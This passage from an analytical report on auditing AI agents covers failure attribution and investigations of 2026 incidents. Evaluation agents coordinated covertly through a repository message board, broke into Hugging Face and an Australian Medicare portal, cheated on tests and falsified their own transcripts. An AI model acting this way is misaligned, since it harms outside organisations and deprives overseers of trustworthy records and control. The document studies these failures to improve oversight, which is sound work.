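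2. An AI agent groups these records into pieces of work, such as a command together with its result, and groups those into phases such as "inspect" or "validate".
3. The same agent adds labelled links. A command may "use" one file and "produce" another, a change may be "checked by" a test, and a result may "support" a claim.
4. The reviewer selects a claim and follows the links back to the files and the original records.

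Kim and colleagues show two examples, both from the coding agent Codex. In the first, the agent summarised hourly air-quality measurements. Its script failed because an optional piece of software was missing, so it changed the script and ran it again. The graph links the final report to its tables and plot, and links those to the failed command, the repair and the successful run.

In the second example, the agent added a route-finding function to the NetworkX software library. The first version passed its tests. The agent then checked how similar functions handle missing points, added a safeguard and wrote another test. Its final report mentions only one passing test run, but the graph shows that the first run covered the main function and the second covered the safeguard. A reviewer would take longer to work out from the transcript what "passed" covers.

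The examples show that such a graph can be built for a real session and can preserve the path from error to repair. Kim and colleagues report no user study, so it is unclear whether reviewers find more mistakes or work faster with the graph. They also did not measure how often its links are correct, and neither example includes a false final claim that the graph exposed. Both sessions involved a single working agent, so the tool's performance on a network is unknown.

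The main risk is that the AI agent drawing the links might attach "supports" to a file that does not support the claim. With the paper order, LEDGER could link "400 boxes" to the stock record, and the link would look the same whether the record listed boxes or reams, so the reviewer would still have to open the record. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that links can be wrong or incomplete, so they keep the original records available.

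### Disagreement, joint causes and responsibility

People do not always agree on which agent or step caused a failure. Chen and colleagues measured agreement among their annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Before the annotators discussed their differences, alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the responsible step. Some automated answers scored as wrong may therefore be ones that a competent person would defend.

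The definition of the cause can also change which step is identified. In TraceElephant, if a later agent had the job of catching a mistake but missed it, the annotators blame that agent, because the task was still recoverable until then. If checking quantities was the coordinator's job, they would choose step 6 of the paper order, while the Who&When rule gives step 2. An audit report should probably include both steps, because the office needs to correct the source of the wrong figure and the check that failed to catch it.

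Joint causes are harder to handle. Suppose the buying agent had also chosen the wrong paper at step 4, at $60 a box instead of $30. Correcting only the quantity gives 40 boxes for $2,400, and correcting only the paper gives 400 boxes for $12,000. Both orders are still over the limit, so the task fails either way and neither error is decisive if the agents otherwise carry on as before. The definition by Zhang and colleagues is unclear here, because it also adjusts later actions "to ensure correctness". Correcting step 2 could therefore include correcting step 4, in which case step 2 would get all the blame.

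*Causal Agent Replay* uses Shapley values, from game theory, to divide the blame among errors. The calculation averages how much each correction adds across every possible order of corrections. Here, whichever correction comes second turns failure into success, so each error gets half the blame. This describes the situation better than blaming a single error would, but the number of combinations grows quickly as more steps are suspected.

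People can agree on what caused a failure and still not know who is responsible for it. Shah and Kathrotia separate technical attribution from legal and organisational responsibility. The research agent made the mistake at step 2, but an employee may have left the units out of the stock record, a supplier may have sold the agent as suitable for stock control, and a manager may have let it place orders without human approval. The auditor needs the contracts, approvals and recorded definitions to decide which of them is responsible.

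### From a traced error to a closed finding

Tracing an error is useful only if somebody corrects it and checks that the correction worked. Deng and colleagues tested whether their diagnoses help correct errors by giving them to Trace2Skill, a system that studies an agent's earlier runs and improves its written instructions. The agents learned from 100 spreadsheet tasks and then attempted 100 others. In four comparisons, accuracy was 6 to 15 percentage points higher with these diagnoses than with Trace2Skill's own. The largest difference was 78%, compared with 63%. This is encouraging, but the experiment covered only spreadsheets, and because it measured average performance, it did not establish that any particular fault had been corrected.

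A retest for a single fault has to allow for chance. Suppose the research agent confuses reams and boxes in one run out of ten. If the office changes its instructions and then sees ten correct runs, the change may have done nothing, because the old instructions would produce ten correct runs in a row about 35% of the time. They would produce thirty in a row only about 4% of the time. The office should also test stock records that really are in boxes, in case the agent now divides every number by ten.

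An auditor can then close the finding with a short record:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | Order for 400 boxes instead of 40, declined on 3 June |
| Cause | Research agent reported reams as boxes, and coordinator did not compare the order with the stock record |
| Evidence | Log of the nine steps, stock record, replay with the corrected quantity |
| Correction | New instructions for both agents, with version numbers and approver |
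| Retest | Wrong quantity in 3 of 30 runs before the change and 0 of 30 after it, plus 20 correct runs with records in boxes |
| Closed by | A named person who did not make the change, 10 June |
| Reopen if | The same confusion occurs again, or a retest fails |

Whoever closes the finding should check that the tested versions are in use everywhere, which nobody did at Knight Capital. The office should also keep the tests and rerun them whenever it changes the model, instructions or tools, because a new model may read "400" as boxes again.

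## The Hugging Face incident: reconstructing what about 1,200 agents did

The experiments on failure attribution dealt with one failed task at a time. In the summer of 2026, investigators had to reconstruct several days of activity by about 1,200 agents, many of which had transcripts millions of tokens long.

In July, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws in software. It started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Some found that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, an internal repository from which they installed software packages. They used these messages mostly to look for ways to cheat on the test. About 700 agents then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

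Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying how the agents behaved. They looked mainly at the agents' activity from 7 to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their evidence and its weaknesses in unusual detail.

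### The message board and the transcripts

The investigators' first dataset was a copy, made by OpenAI on 20 July, of the part of Artifactory that held the main message board. It contained about 20 million files and folders. Agents posted a message by creating a folder with the text as its name, and they began these names with "zz". About 1.2 million entries fitted this pattern. Most were pieces of files, which agents shared by splitting them into hundreds or thousands of parts. After reassembling the files, the investigators counted about 6,000 of them and 63,000 other messages. They estimate that the entries they could not classify include a few thousand more, which would bring the total to over 70,000.

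They decoded 4,489 of the files but inspected far fewer. They and an OpenAI researcher also examined the other 18.8 million entries and concluded that these did not look like deliberate communication.

The second dataset contained about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning text. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

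The investigators needed both the board and the transcripts. The board recorded what agents told one another, but not what they did next or whether they believed it. Each transcript covered one agent's actions and reasoning, but included other agents' messages only if that agent read them.

### Finding the right transcripts

OpenAI searched tens of thousands of transcripts for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems, and initially supplied about 285. Wijk and colleagues tested this set by taking 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the intrusion, and they could trace only three to their authors. OpenAI searched again and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages clearly about the intrusion and traced a quarter of them. Allowing for authors that the search had missed, OpenAI estimated that the set covered roughly 30%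 of the activity.

For the investigators' third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI used a simpler search, selecting every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

The second search worked better because it did not depend on what anyone already knew about the attack. A search for known signs of an intrusion tends to miss agents that contributed in other ways, such as by passing on a file. The larger set also changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified some of their own records, and that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a project stage, was part of an agent's name.

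### Matching messages to their authors

A message on the board contains text and usually a name. The transcript of the agent that posted it should contain a tool call that creates a folder with the same text, and the transcripts of agents that read it should contain that text in the results of a later call. An investigator can use these matches to trace information from one agent to the next.

Records explain only part of the search for Hugging Face passwords. They show that on 9 July an agent asked on the board whether anyone had credentials for the site, and that the next morning an agent named 38148c found some and posted them. Wijk and colleagues think 38148c had received the assignment from an agent called MARB051, because its reasoning mentions the need to report to "MARB". This inference is plausible, but they added the detail after leaving OpenAI's offices and could not check it.

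To match messages on a larger scale, the investigators had a language model read each stretch of transcript, pick out the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read, and connect the two lists. The resulting database contained about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, more than the board itself. Some were duplicates, and many were probably messages that agents had tried and failed to post. The database is therefore better for studying what agents were working on than for counting messages.

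They also used matching to test whether the final set of transcripts was complete. They took 100 random messages, excluding files, and had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that produced each one:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a reset had erased the action | 2 |
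| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found an agent that probably wrote a script that sent the message | 1 |
| Found no author | 1 |

The table's rows add up to 101. The four middle rows contain seven messages, but the report's text gives six, so one message probably appears twice.

In a reset, an agent's computing environment returned to an earlier state. This erased recent activity from the transcript and the agent's memory, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. Both messages in the reset row came from the same agent, which had noticed posts under its name that it did not remember writing.

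The author was in the dataset for 99 of the 100 messages, so Wijk and colleagues conclude that their agents produced well over 95% of the board's activity. The exact action was in the dataset for 93, so they estimate that they could see a bit over 90% of the activity. With a sample of 100, 93 matches are compatible with a true share from about 86% to 97%. A separate estimate suggests that resets erased 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board, which supports the result.

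An AI agent did the searching, and its mistakes probably made the dataset look less complete than it was. Any match it missed was counted as a gap, while false matches are easy to catch by checking whether the text is in the tool call. A more serious limitation is that the sample came from the board, so the test could not have detected agents that communicated only elsewhere.

### Rebuilding the time of each action

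The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators it could not recover the timestamps within the available time and computing budget. Without them, nobody could place 1,200 transcripts on a single timeline.

Wijk and colleagues looked for steps where an agent's transcript showed the time, for example because the agent ran a command that displays the date or received a dated reply from a website. They then assumed that the steps in between were evenly spaced. If a transcript shows 14:00 at step 200 and 14:10 at step 300, they would date step 250 to 14:05. The estimate is wrong if the steps took unequal amounts of time. If step 201 was a download that lasted eight minutes, step 250 happened at about 14:09. Many of the dated replies used for these estimates existed only because agents had reached the internet without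 permission.

In one of two checks on the method, the investigators hid a known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. They did this about 139,000 times. The median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. But known times tend to occur in clusters, so this test mostly covers stretches where times are easy to estimate.

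For the second check, OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. Ten happened at moments when the agent had seen the time, and the other ten fell between such moments. The method's estimates were right to within a few seconds for the first group and a few minutes for the second. Twenty is a small sample, but these times came from outside the transcripts, so they could have exposed a systematic error that the first check would have missed.

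Errors of this size hardly affect the broad sequence, such as the sharp rise in the number of agents attacking Hugging Face on the morning of 11 July. They matter when two agents made the same discovery minutes apart, though matching can sometimes settle the order, because an agent must write a message before another can read it. Neither method resolved the timing of one event, which seemed to have happened before the message board existed. The investigators suspect that the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was far off or their software had misread the event.

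### Shared credentials and self-chosen names

Login records, where investigators of a break-in usually start, were of little use for telling the agents apart because OpenAI had given many of them the same credentials for Artifactory. OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new work on 5 and 6 July, after an earlier compromise of the repository. The board that agents set up two days later still did not verify who was posting, and one agent noted in its reasoning that anyone could post under any name.

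The same problem arose at Hugging Face. The credentials that 38148c posted belonged to real users, and any agent on the board could try them. A login with one of them would have pointed to an innocent user, though any of several hundred agents could have made it. OpenAI reports that the agent found 14 credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two that worked, but they may have been counting different things.

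The only remaining identifiers were the names that agents chose for themselves. Many agents named themselves after their task, so agents with the same task had similar names, and at least one agent posted under another's name by mistake. The investigators were at first unsure whether a name always referred to the same agent. Once they had the larger set of transcripts, they could trace nearly any message to its author by finding the matching tool call, and they found that names were usually consistent. They therefore relied on the tool call as evidence of who wrote a message and used the name mainly as a hint about where to look.

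On 13 July, after the case of mistaken identity, some agents began to sign their messages. Nineteen published a key and together signed 429 messages by the end of the day, under 1% of the messages on the board. A valid signature could not show which agent held the key, because only the agent's own claim linked it to the key. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

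### Gaps, false entries and reasons for trust

Agents also had a different message board on Artifactory about five hours before the main one, and they exchanged some files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the copied part of the repository held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues found nothing to contradict this but did not examine it carefully. Their own searches of the transcripts suggested that other channels carried a small minority of the communication.

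Some transcripts also stop too early. In the sample of 100, three messages appeared between 30 minutes and three and a half hours after the end of the transcript that should have contained them. Nobody knows how many other transcripts are incomplete.

The early history is missing too. OpenAI replaced its Artifactory installation on 6 July, which cleared the previous message board. The investigators saw one transcript from before that date and none of the messages. OpenAI says it preserved the old installation's storage, so the messages may still exist.

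Over 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified. Wijk and colleagues still think the overall picture is sound, for several reasons. The false entries they found were small tests and easy to recognise. If some agents had falsified their records extensively and invisibly, the investigators would have expected to find intermediate cases too, and they found none. Agents that explained why they wanted to change their transcripts said they wanted to fool the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read them. They did not mention human investigators. Some agents also tried to delete or edit messages on the board, but the investigators never saw an attempt succeed.

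The argument about intermediate cases is reasonable, but it assumes that agents improved gradually and tested in the open. The argument from motive is weaker than it looks, because a record falsified to fool a scorer also misleads an auditor. The two datasets largely agree, and this is a better argument because such agreement would be unlikely if agents had rewritten either one on a large scale.

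Wijk and colleagues could not rule out falsification subtle enough to leave no trace in a transcript. They also could not rule out later changes to the board. By 19 July agents had gained administrator access to systems that ran Artifactory, and OpenAI copied the board a day later. The investigators had no transcripts from that period.

### AI analysts, including a model that took part

A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours to read a three-million-token transcript, and roughly a century of full-time work to read 1,300 of that length. The three investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided for free.

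The investigators ran twelve searches across the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to alert a human. For every stretch of text, a model listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, then wrote a summary. The searches produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to read much of the output from three of them.

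The figure of about 700 attackers comes from one of these searches. It includes both agents that attacked Hugging Face's systems and agents that did something clearly useful to the attack, such as looking for exposed passwords. It is therefore more accurate to say that about 700 agents took part in the break-in than that they all broke in.

Wijk and colleagues report several errors by their AI analysts:

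- One left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time.
- One invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- An early search for deception missed the falsified entries altogether.
- A search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description, but the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst reviewing the case suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because the other agents on the board had approved the change, even though those agents were intruders too.

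GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. An accounting firm would not let a suspect's close colleague summarize the evidence, even under supervision. The investigators noticed no lies in GPT-5.6 Sol's work, but they are not confident they would have detected any. They add that reading the transcripts might have encouraged the model to side with the agents.

The conflict affects some findings more than others. Anyone with the data can repeat a count of signed messages or check that a text appears in a tool call. The conclusion that agents rarely tried to deceive humans depends much more on the model's judgement, and a biased analyst would favour that conclusion. The investigators could have had a second model, from an unrelated developer, repeat the most sensitive searches, and they could have planted known examples to see how many each model found. OpenAI could have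 run an openly available model on its own computers to avoid sending confidential transcripts to a competitor.

Wijk and colleagues believe that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also point out that, without AI, they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had.

### Hugging Face's own reconstruction

Hugging Face, the target of the break-in, also investigated it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 events and an intrusion that spread over a weekend. The company did not yet know whose agents were responsible or which model they used.

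Hugging Face also used AI to read the log, and reports that this took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model, and ran it on its own computers, so it also didn't have to send the stolen passwords in the log to another company. Wijk and colleagues had trouble with similar filters until OpenAI turned them off.

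Hugging Face's postmortem of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), gives a fuller account. It covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, in about 6,280 groups, according to the passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face's animated replay of the events, also titled *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613.

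Hugging Face reconstructed these actions by recovering logs from an outside computing environment that the agents had used as a base and matching them to records from its own platform. The replay begins with activity inside that environment only, so the total includes steps the agents took before they reached Hugging Face. The agents fully controlled the environment and could have altered its logs, so the match with Hugging Face's own records is important.

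### What two records can establish

The two investigations answer different questions:

| Question | OpenAI's transcripts and message board | Hugging Face's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents took part? | Mostly known | Unknown |
| Why did they do it? | Stated in their reasoning text | Inferred from their actions |
| What did they reach? | What the agents saw or claimed | What the company's systems recorded |
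| When did they lose access? | 13 July | 13 July |

Hugging Face inferred that the attacker wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most of them wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Many agents were already convinced that their tasks had no solution, so an answer key would not have helped them. The agents were cheating under either explanation, but an investigator with only the server records would have got their motive wrong.

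Hugging Face's record is the better evidence of damage. An agent may falsely claim on a message board that it has broken into a system, and Hugging Face could check. An agent also could not change Hugging Face's logs by falsifying its own transcript.

The companies connected the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents through stolen credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI, during its internal investigation, found Hugging Face credentials that its agents had used. It asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. The credentials had served as an unplanned shared identifier, similar to the order numbers that link brokers' reports.

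The records are not fully independent. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's postmortem, so agreement between the later accounts is weaker evidence than it seems. The disclosure of 16 July is more independent, because Hugging Face wrote it before learning that OpenAI was involved. The weekend mentioned in the disclosure was 11 and 12 July, which fits the times that Wijk and colleagues later reconstructed from the transcripts.

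SC Media's *Dead drops in public* is a third record that can be used as a check. It appears to come from a company that sells threat monitoring, and it describes 544 objects that agents had left in two public repositories. The objects were uploaded between 17:01 on 11 July and 01:38 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues estimate that many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped around 01:30 that night. The uploads ended within minutes of that estimate, although the two times came from different sources.

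A more thorough test would have checked each of Hugging Face's 17,613 actions against the transcripts. An action with no matching transcript would have pointed to a missing agent, even one that never used the message board. Wijk and colleagues do not report such a comparison, and they took some technical details of the break-in from the two companies' timelines. The comparison would have been difficult because many agents shared credentials and an outside base, and the reconstructed times could be off by minutes.

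### Applying the five conditions

By the conditions in "Auditable Agents", the incident scores well for *action recoverability*, at least for messages. The board supplied a separate list of actions, so 93 out of 100 is an estimate of coverage, which a single log could not have provided. Nobody has published a similar estimate for the commands used in the break-in. Fidelity was lower because the transcripts lacked times and some entries were false.

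*Lifecycle coverage* was worse. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process stopped the agents at 01:30 on 12 July, but they do not know what it was and did not examine the ends of those transcripts. A closing record that included the reason for stopping, as Sharif recommends, could have shown the cause.

*Policy checkability* was good for the main question, whether the agents were allowed to break into another company. Their instructions allowed them to use only one specified vulnerability, so the break-in was plainly a violation, and many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that it was out of scope. It is harder to judge agents that carried out assignments from other agents. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have thought these assignments were legitimate instructions. A recorded definition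 of whose instructions an agent could follow would have settled whether they were legitimate.

For *responsibility attribution*, the investigators could often trace assignments between agents. In 9 of 30 randomly chosen transcripts, the agent had received work that originated with a single coordinator. But hundreds of agents contributed discoveries, so no single chain of assignments accounts for the break-in. The investigators also traced responsibility only as far as the agents, because OpenAI's safeguards and response were outside the agreed scope.

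*Evidence integrity* was the hardest condition to assess. Wijk and colleagues mention no signatures or hash chains for verifying the transcripts or the copy of the board. They relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had not redacted the transcripts, and on their own searches for signs of tampering. If OpenAI had deposited a daily fingerprint of the board with an outsider, the investigators could have checked whether anyone had changed the older messages before 20 July. Fingerprints would not have exposed the false transcript entries, so the investigators would still have needed records from a system the agents did not control.

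## Warnings, disclosure and outside investigators: how AI companies handled their incidents

Wijk and colleagues studied what the agents did, but OpenAI's conduct was outside their agreed scope. An administrative audit would cover when staff noticed that something was wrong, who could have stopped the agents, and how soon the company told the organisations affected. Almost all the public evidence on the first two points comes from OpenAI's own report of 26 August. OpenAI is an interested party, though its report includes several facts unfavourable to the company.

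### The warnings before the break-in

On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found the note and added their own. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly with the help of these notes. Around that time, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and noticed forbidden internet access.

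On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff to a port sweep, in which a program tries many machines on a network to see which will accept a connection. Responders traced the sweep to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to post messages to each other and to reach the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

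The agents carried on, and their heavy use of Artifactory made it fail late on 4 July. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an administrator account that agents had created and add-ons that let them run commands. OpenAI took the installation offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement without the known flaw. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, still the afternoon of 7 July in California.

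OpenAI's report answers the questions an auditor would ask at each of these points only in part:

| Date | Who knew | Who decided | Record mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An unnamed internal team | Not stated | None |
| 27 June | On-call responders | The responders advised, but OpenAI does not identify who had the final word | The alert, but no reasons for the advice |
| 5 July | Incident responders | Not stated | A security incident, formally opened |
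| 7 July | Not stated | Not stated | None for the decision to resume |
| 19 July | Security staff, and later executives | Not stated | The alert and the investigation that followed |

OpenAI writes that, at the time of the repairs of 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. Responders had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen it a month before that, but the information was apparently not kept where those leaders would find it.

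This probably affected the repairs. OpenAI treated the problem as a compromised server, removing the shared credentials and blocking the routes the agents had used, but agents that had learned to look for one another soon built a new board. Someone who knew about the earlier board might have asked why isolated agents were talking at all, and whether it was safe to restart them. A single incident record, opened in May and still open in July, would have linked the warnings, as a shared order number links trades at different brokers, and whoever approved the restart would have had to consider those questions.

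Hindsight makes it easy to judge the on-call staff too harshly, since an agent scanning a network during a hacking test may have looked like it was doing its job. Their advice is harder to defend because they had recognised the agents' route into the wider network. OpenAI does not give their reasons or say whether they had the authority to stop a run that researchers wanted to finish, so an outsider cannot tell whether the staff judged poorly or the procedure was badly designed. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

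Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. That is fair for the days of the attack, but the alerts of 27 June and 5 July did work. On 27 June, the failure was in how people interpreted the alert.

### Detection and containment

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion there had affected its data. On 19 July, after agents had started attacking OpenAI's own systems, a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests connected with Artifactory's access rights. That alert led responders to stolen credentials, found on 20 July, that linked the attack to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

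Containment took longer than it first appeared. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the model family behind the attack was shut down. On 29 July, OpenAI found another version from the same family and shut that down too. Knight Capital's technician had similarly missed one of eight servers. With an up-to-date register of running models, OpenAI could have checked the first report.

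### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI is adding a procedure for misbehaving agents to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. It will list the behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and grade them by severity. It will also specify which teams respond, and who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. This last part addresses the biggest gap in the table above, which is who made the decision of 7 July.

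OpenAI now uses AI monitors to read agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects the paged teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. People still have to order this pause, although CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) describes it as automatic. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

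Under this rule, the responders on 27 June would have been expected to stop the run by default, rather than look for a reason to stop it, because they knew the alert was genuine. This assumes the alert would have counted as severe enough to page them, and a port sweep during a hacking test might not have.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitors would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI built the current system knowing what had happened, and detecting a past incident is easier than detecting a new one. A page would also have helped only if the person who answered it had treated it more seriously than the on-call staff did in June.

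Much of the plan describes work that has yet to be done. An outsider checking in a year whether it had worked would need the dated alerts, the decision on each, the name of whoever made it, and the time between alert and decision.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, while the earlier message board was still in use, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament in November. Assigned to research medical spending, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme run by the agency Services Australia. It sent instructions through the public reporting page, and the server carried them out without requiring a password.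 The agent read parts of the internal program files, listed others and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

The breach went unnoticed for almost two months. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, a search it began after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The company published its long report on Hugging Face two weeks later, but it did not tell Services Australia about the breach until 10 September, in an email that arrived at 2:42 a.m. Australian time. That was 29 days after the internal record and almost twelve weeks after the breach. For comparison, the EU will generally give providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report a serious incident.

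The email then moved slowly through the government:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 September | The email reaches an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody notices it |
| 11 September | Staff find it in a daily sweep, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 14 September | After a weekend, the security team starts to check whether the flaw is real |
| 15 September | The team confirms that it is |
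| Nine days after the email | The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity bodies learn of the breach |

Services Australia could have been quicker, but OpenAI's choice of inbox and wording probably slowed it down. The email reported a "security vulnerability", as an outside researcher would for a weakness that nobody had exploited yet. Although OpenAI explained in the text that a model had already exploited it, a busy team sorting tips may not treat such a message as a confirmed break-in.

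Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. He said staff had used the inbox because they saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

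Waiting for facts helps avoid false alarms. OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, and recipients would start to ignore the notices if many were mistaken. But the delay did more harm here than it would have in the Hugging Face case, because Hugging Face had found the intrusion by itself. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without the email. Until it arrived, Services Australia had no reason to preserve its server logs, which were the only evidence OpenAI did not control. A short notice in August, marked as preliminary, would have let the agency save them.

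OpenAI has promised to notify affected parties immediately, even with partial information, and to review its agents' activity back to November 2025 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Kwon told the hearing that real-time monitoring had already enabled the company to alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than twelve weeks, but the hack also means that OpenAI's agents were still getting into government systems in the autumn.

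### Anthropic's incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The earliest of these incidents was in April. A fourth, from January, came to light only in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accessed outside systems in the January incident, and that the company had to search about 481 million transcripts to find all four.

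The cause was a configuration error. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the real internet. The description of the test was wrong, which is a different fault from an agent ignoring a correct description. The false description may also have made the incidents harder to find, because an agent that believes its target is simulated has no reason to write that it is breaking a rule. If Anthropic had stored the actual network settings with each transcript, it could have identified the runs with an open connection without interpreting what the agent was thinking.

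| Incident | When it happened | When and how the company found it | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July, after an alert about a later attack | Victim told the same day, public on 21 July |
| Medicare (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August, in a review of past runs | Agency told on 10 September |
| First three (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July, in stored transcripts | 30 July |
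| Fourth (Anthropic) | January | August, in stored transcripts | In a later account of all four |

Neither company found any of these breaches through a live alarm about the breach itself. They found most of them later by searching transcripts they had kept. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, the minimum period the EU sets for keeping logs of high-risk AI systems, it could not have found the January incident in August.

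Such searches are expensive. In the week before the Sydney hearing, OpenAI said it was spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models examine about 50 petabytes of data. The results of these searches are also hard for outsiders to check. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, testified that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government website. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the search was to find a breach. OpenAI's first search for transcripts of the Hugging Face attack missed most of the relevant activity, and it took outside investigators to show this.

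### The terms of the METR investigation

Those investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, worked under an agreement reached on 29 July. Wijk and colleagues set out its terms in their report:

- *Scope.* OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the agreement covered seven questions about the agents and their behaviour. OpenAI asked for one of these, on whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the problem.
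- *Access.* OpenAI supplied datasets and let the investigators talk to nine researchers in some depth. They could not search its systems directly or run the model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had locked away.
- *Publication.* The investigators were free to describe the general scope and terms. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, and it also commented on the draft. A statement at the top tells readers whether important redactions remain unexplained.
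- *Payment.* METR took no fee, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained over 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context on how the main model had been trained and used.

### Was the investigation independent?

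The critics object mainly to the review's scope. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, pointed out in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* that the review would be brief and not a comprehensive search for root causes, as METR itself had made clear. The essay *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* goes further, arguing that outsiders do not know enough about what happened inside OpenAI before and after the attack, and might never know.

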